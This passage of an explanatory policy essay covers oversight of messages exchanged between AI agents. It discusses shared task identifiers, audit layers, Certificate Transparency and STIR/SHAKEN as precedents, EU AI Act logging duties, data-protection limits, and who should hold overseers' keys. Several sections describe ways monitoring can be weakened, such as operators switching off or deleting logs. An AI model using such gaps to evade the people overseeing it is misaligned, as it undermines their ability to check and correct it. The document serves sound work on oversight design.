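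The task identifier is the hardest of these fields to get right. A2A already has an identifier that agents working towards the same goal can share, but MCP and the payment protocol would have to carry it too. Trammell noted that companies already attach tracking numbers to messages between their own programs, but that this works only in closed environments. The supplier could drop the buyer's number or replace it with its own. If it kept the number, anyone who could read both companies' entries could tell which deals belonged together, which the companies may not want.

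An overseer who wants to read the messages also needs software that can find the price in both an A2A offer and a payment request, which put it in different places. Seven formats require seven adapters that translate messages into one common form. That is more manageable than the 21 translators needed to connect every pair directly, but the adapters need maintenance as the formats change. For example, a log that grouped MCP messages by session would have needed another method when MCP dropped sessions in July 2026.

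Parts of such a layer exist. Cisco's AGNTCY project includes a monitoring tool that adds measurements of AI agents to OpenTelemetry, a widely used open system for collecting data about running software. LeMagIT's *Réseaux d’IA : Cisco lance la V1 d’Agntcy, l’Internet des agents* (2026) reports that Cisco presents the project as a complement to A2A and MCP, and that the tool has been part of a commercial product since September 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation's *CHAP* describes a protocol that works alongside MCP and records when people approve, override or hand over work, so that others can replay and verify those decisions. NIST plans to examine what logs of AI systems should contain, including forensic evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

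Monitoring tools are built for the company that runs the agents. That company can switch the tools off, sample the data or delete it, so a third party couldn't rely on them without signatures and outside witnesses. Still, a shared audit layer seems the most realistic form of the proposal, because a company could adopt it without giving up MCP or persuading its partners to. Opinion in the United States also leans towards it. An official said in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) that NIST received about 650 responses to its February 2026 paper on agents' identities, and that more respondents wanted to develop existing standards than to start again.

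### How browsers made logging compulsory

Certificate Transparency is the best precedent for getting a whole industry to log something. The IETF published the first specification in June 2013, and Google then introduced it in stages through its Chrome browser.

From January 2015, Chrome required log timestamps for the most expensive type of certificate, for which the authority checks the customer's legal identity. A certificate without them still worked, but Chrome no longer displayed the company's name in green. Later that year, the logs helped reveal that the certificate authority Symantec had issued test certificates for Google's domains without permission. In response, Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. Chrome extended the requirement to every new certificate from a publicly trusted authority from 30 April 2018, and showed a full-page warning for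 any site that broke it. Apple introduced a similar rule that October.

*The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) had found that 33% of observed connections supported the system. Once the rule took effect, certificates from an authority that didn't log them were almost worthless, because sites using them would stop working for more than half of the world's web users. Certificates issued before the deadline had expired by about the middle of 2021. Firefox began enforcing logging on desktop computers only in February 2025, when few certificates were still unlogged.

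Certificate authorities handled the timestamps, so Google didn't have to persuade millions of website owners, most of whom never noticed. Each browser also ran the same simple check for every site. Because Google began with a minor penalty and exempted old certificates, few users had a reason to switch browsers.

### Signed telephone calls

STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for signing the caller's number, did worse even though it was backed by law. A telephone company signs each outgoing call with one of three levels of assurance. At level A, the company knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. At level B, it knows only the customer. At level C, it knows only where the call entered its network. The receiving company checks the signature and can warn the person being called.

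Congress passed the TRACED Act in December 2019, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered large telephone companies to comply by 30 June 2021. Many smaller ones had until 2022 or 2023. The order applied only to the parts of their networks that use internet technology. Older equipment can't carry the signature, so a signed call that passes through it arrives unsigned. TransNexus, a company that sells call-authentication software, found that roughly 40% of calls still had a signature on arrival in 2024. Even a few old networks can remove many signatures. If each of four networks on a call's route had an 80% chance of preserving the signature, only 41% (0.8⁴) of signatures would survive. In 2025 the FCC proposed requiring call authentication on the older networks too.

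YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans still received about 53 billion automated calls in 2024, up from 50 billion in 2021, including wanted ones such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half over the same period, so signing may have helped, along with call blocking and prosecutions. But a salesman who calls from his own number gets a valid level A signature, because the system only identifies the caller and doesn't evaluate the call itself.

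| | Certificate Transparency | STIR/SHAKEN |
|---|---|---|
| Lever | Browsers reject unlogged certificates | US law, with fines and exclusion from other companies' networks |
| Who had to change | A few browser makers and the certificate authorities | Thousands of telephone companies |
| Adoption | A third of observed connections in 2018, nearly all by 2021 | Roughly 40% of calls signed on arrival in 2024 |
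| What remained | False certificates that nobody looks for | Unwanted calls from properly identified callers |

The FCC has a power similar to a browser's. Telephone companies must refuse calls that come directly from a company missing from an FCC database, and in August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from it. But the FCC can't require a foreign telephone company to sign its calls. A call from a country without the system gets at most a signature from the American company that accepted it, usually at level C.

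Agents' messages are more like telephone calls than certificates, because they pass through many companies and an agent can fall back on email or a web form that has no place for a log receipt. An oversight protocol would therefore do best to start where one company can refuse agents without a receipt, as browsers refuse certificates without one. Shopify, for example, could do this for all its merchants at once. It would have to enforce the rule leniently at first, as Google did, because a shop that refuses an order loses a sale. Maynard reports that shoppers are already complaining about agents that can't complete a purchase.

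### The EU's duties and their limits

The EU's AI Act comes closest of any law to requiring a record of what agents do. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs throughout their lifetime, and these logs must help to identify risks and allow the companies involved to monitor the systems. The companies that supply and use such a system must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, including by understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. A company that breaches these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

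These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, credit and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The list leaves out a lot of agents. An agent that controls a town's water supply would probably count as high-risk if it serves as a safety component, but one that orders 500 pumps for the same town probably wouldn't. The logging duty also doesn't require signatures, hashes or independent recorders. A company could comply by keeping a log that its own staff can edit, and could delete it before an auditor arrived a year later, unless another law required it to keep the data longer.

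The Act also regulates each system separately. Suppose a bank's agent rejects a loan because another company's agent sent it the wrong income. Each company may have to log its own system, but they don't have to use the same task identifier or link their logs. Under Article 14, a person at the bank can stop the bank's agent, but can't stop the other company's agent from sending the same wrong figure to other banks. The Act requires written agreements with suppliers of parts for a high-risk system, which might cover an agent the bank has hired but is unlikely to cover every agent that contacts the bank.

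Data-protection law, by contrast, limits record-keeping. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. It allows logging for a good reason, such as a legal duty, but the chance that an overseer might someday find the messages useful doesn't justify keeping every message from a clinic's agent for decades. In many cases, people can also ask a company to erase their data, which is hard to do with a record designed so that nobody can remove anything.

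The audit layer described above avoids most of this conflict, because the companies keep the messages and the log stores only a hash. When a company deletes a message along with its random number, nobody can reconstruct the text from the hash. The European Data Protection Board's 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains advise against putting personal data on the chain if doing so conflicts with data-protection principles. However, the names of the sender and recipient can be personal data too, for example when a patient's assistant writes to a cancer clinic. The log would need temporary pseudonyms for such agents, which would make it harder to find the person responsible.

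### No authority over every country

The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce results used there, but it doesn't cover two agents that trade pumps between Brazil and Indonesia. Governments can also give the same company conflicting orders. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American cloud provider may have to hand over messages it stores in Europe. Article 48 of the GDPR recognises such foreign orders only if they rest on an international agreement, although it allows transfers on other legal grounds. If there were a universal log, any government with jurisdiction over the log's keeper could demand its records too.

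No international body can impose a protocol on all states. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that includes nearly every country, publishes technical recommendations that governments may ignore. A treaty binds only the states that join it. When the ITU revised its telecommunications treaty in Dubai in 2012, 89 countries signed and 55 of those present did not, including the United States and Britain, partly because they feared it would give governments more control over the internet. Countries would probably be more divided over a treaty that let governments read agents' messages.

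The ITU and the World Bank are now pushing for international rules on agents' identity, authority and accountability. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports a World Bank specialist's view that current infrastructure is strong at identifying the person who approves an action but weak at proving that someone may represent a company. The specialist said the means to confirm that a particular action is within an agent's authority is still "to be built". An ITU focus group on these issues scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November 2026. Shared rules would make agents' messages easier to attribute across borders, even if no country agreed to share their contents.

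### Who should hold the overseer's keys

Companies have a good case for holding the keys to their own agents' messages. They know what an order is for, they can stop it quickly, and they don't have to show trade secrets to an outside reader. But a company may have something to hide itself, and one that profits from an illegal export has no reason to look for it.

An outside auditor is more independent and, if it works for several companies, can compare their records. The AI companies that signed the US government's accord on AI safety agreed to engage an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. But the accord is voluntary, and an auditor may hesitate to offend a company that pays it. Audits can also miss serious problems, as they did at DigiNotar,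 which passed its yearly audits before it collapsed.

Supporters of a public authority can reply that neither of these can compel anyone. Only the state can order a company to hand over messages, punish it for refusing, and act for people outside the contract, such as a town whose water supply fails. In a democracy, a public authority also answers to courts and voters. But governments change, and a new one could use a key against journalists that was previously used against smugglers. Giving keys to a public authority or an outside auditor also brings back the security risks of key escrow.

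When an agent acts for a private person, that person also has a claim to decide who sees its messages. The Personal Agent Protocol lets customers decide how much access their agent gets, and only the agent's owner can read Figuera's receipts. If a patient can refuse to show her employer a letter, it would be odd if she couldn't also keep her assistant's messages from the assistant's maker.

The authority may not need a standing key. The AI Act already lets authorities demand a high-risk system's logs from its provider with a reasoned request, and an oversight protocol could work the same way. The company would keep the messages, and their hashes would be stored in a log outside its control. If the authority suspected that the pumps were going to a banned destination, it could order the company to produce the offer and check the text against the hash. The company could still refuse or claim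 that it had lost the message, so the law could set a fixed retention period and a heavy penalty for failing to produce any logged message. Requesting messages this way is too slow to stop an offer before the supplier accepts it, so the company's own gateway would have to block it.
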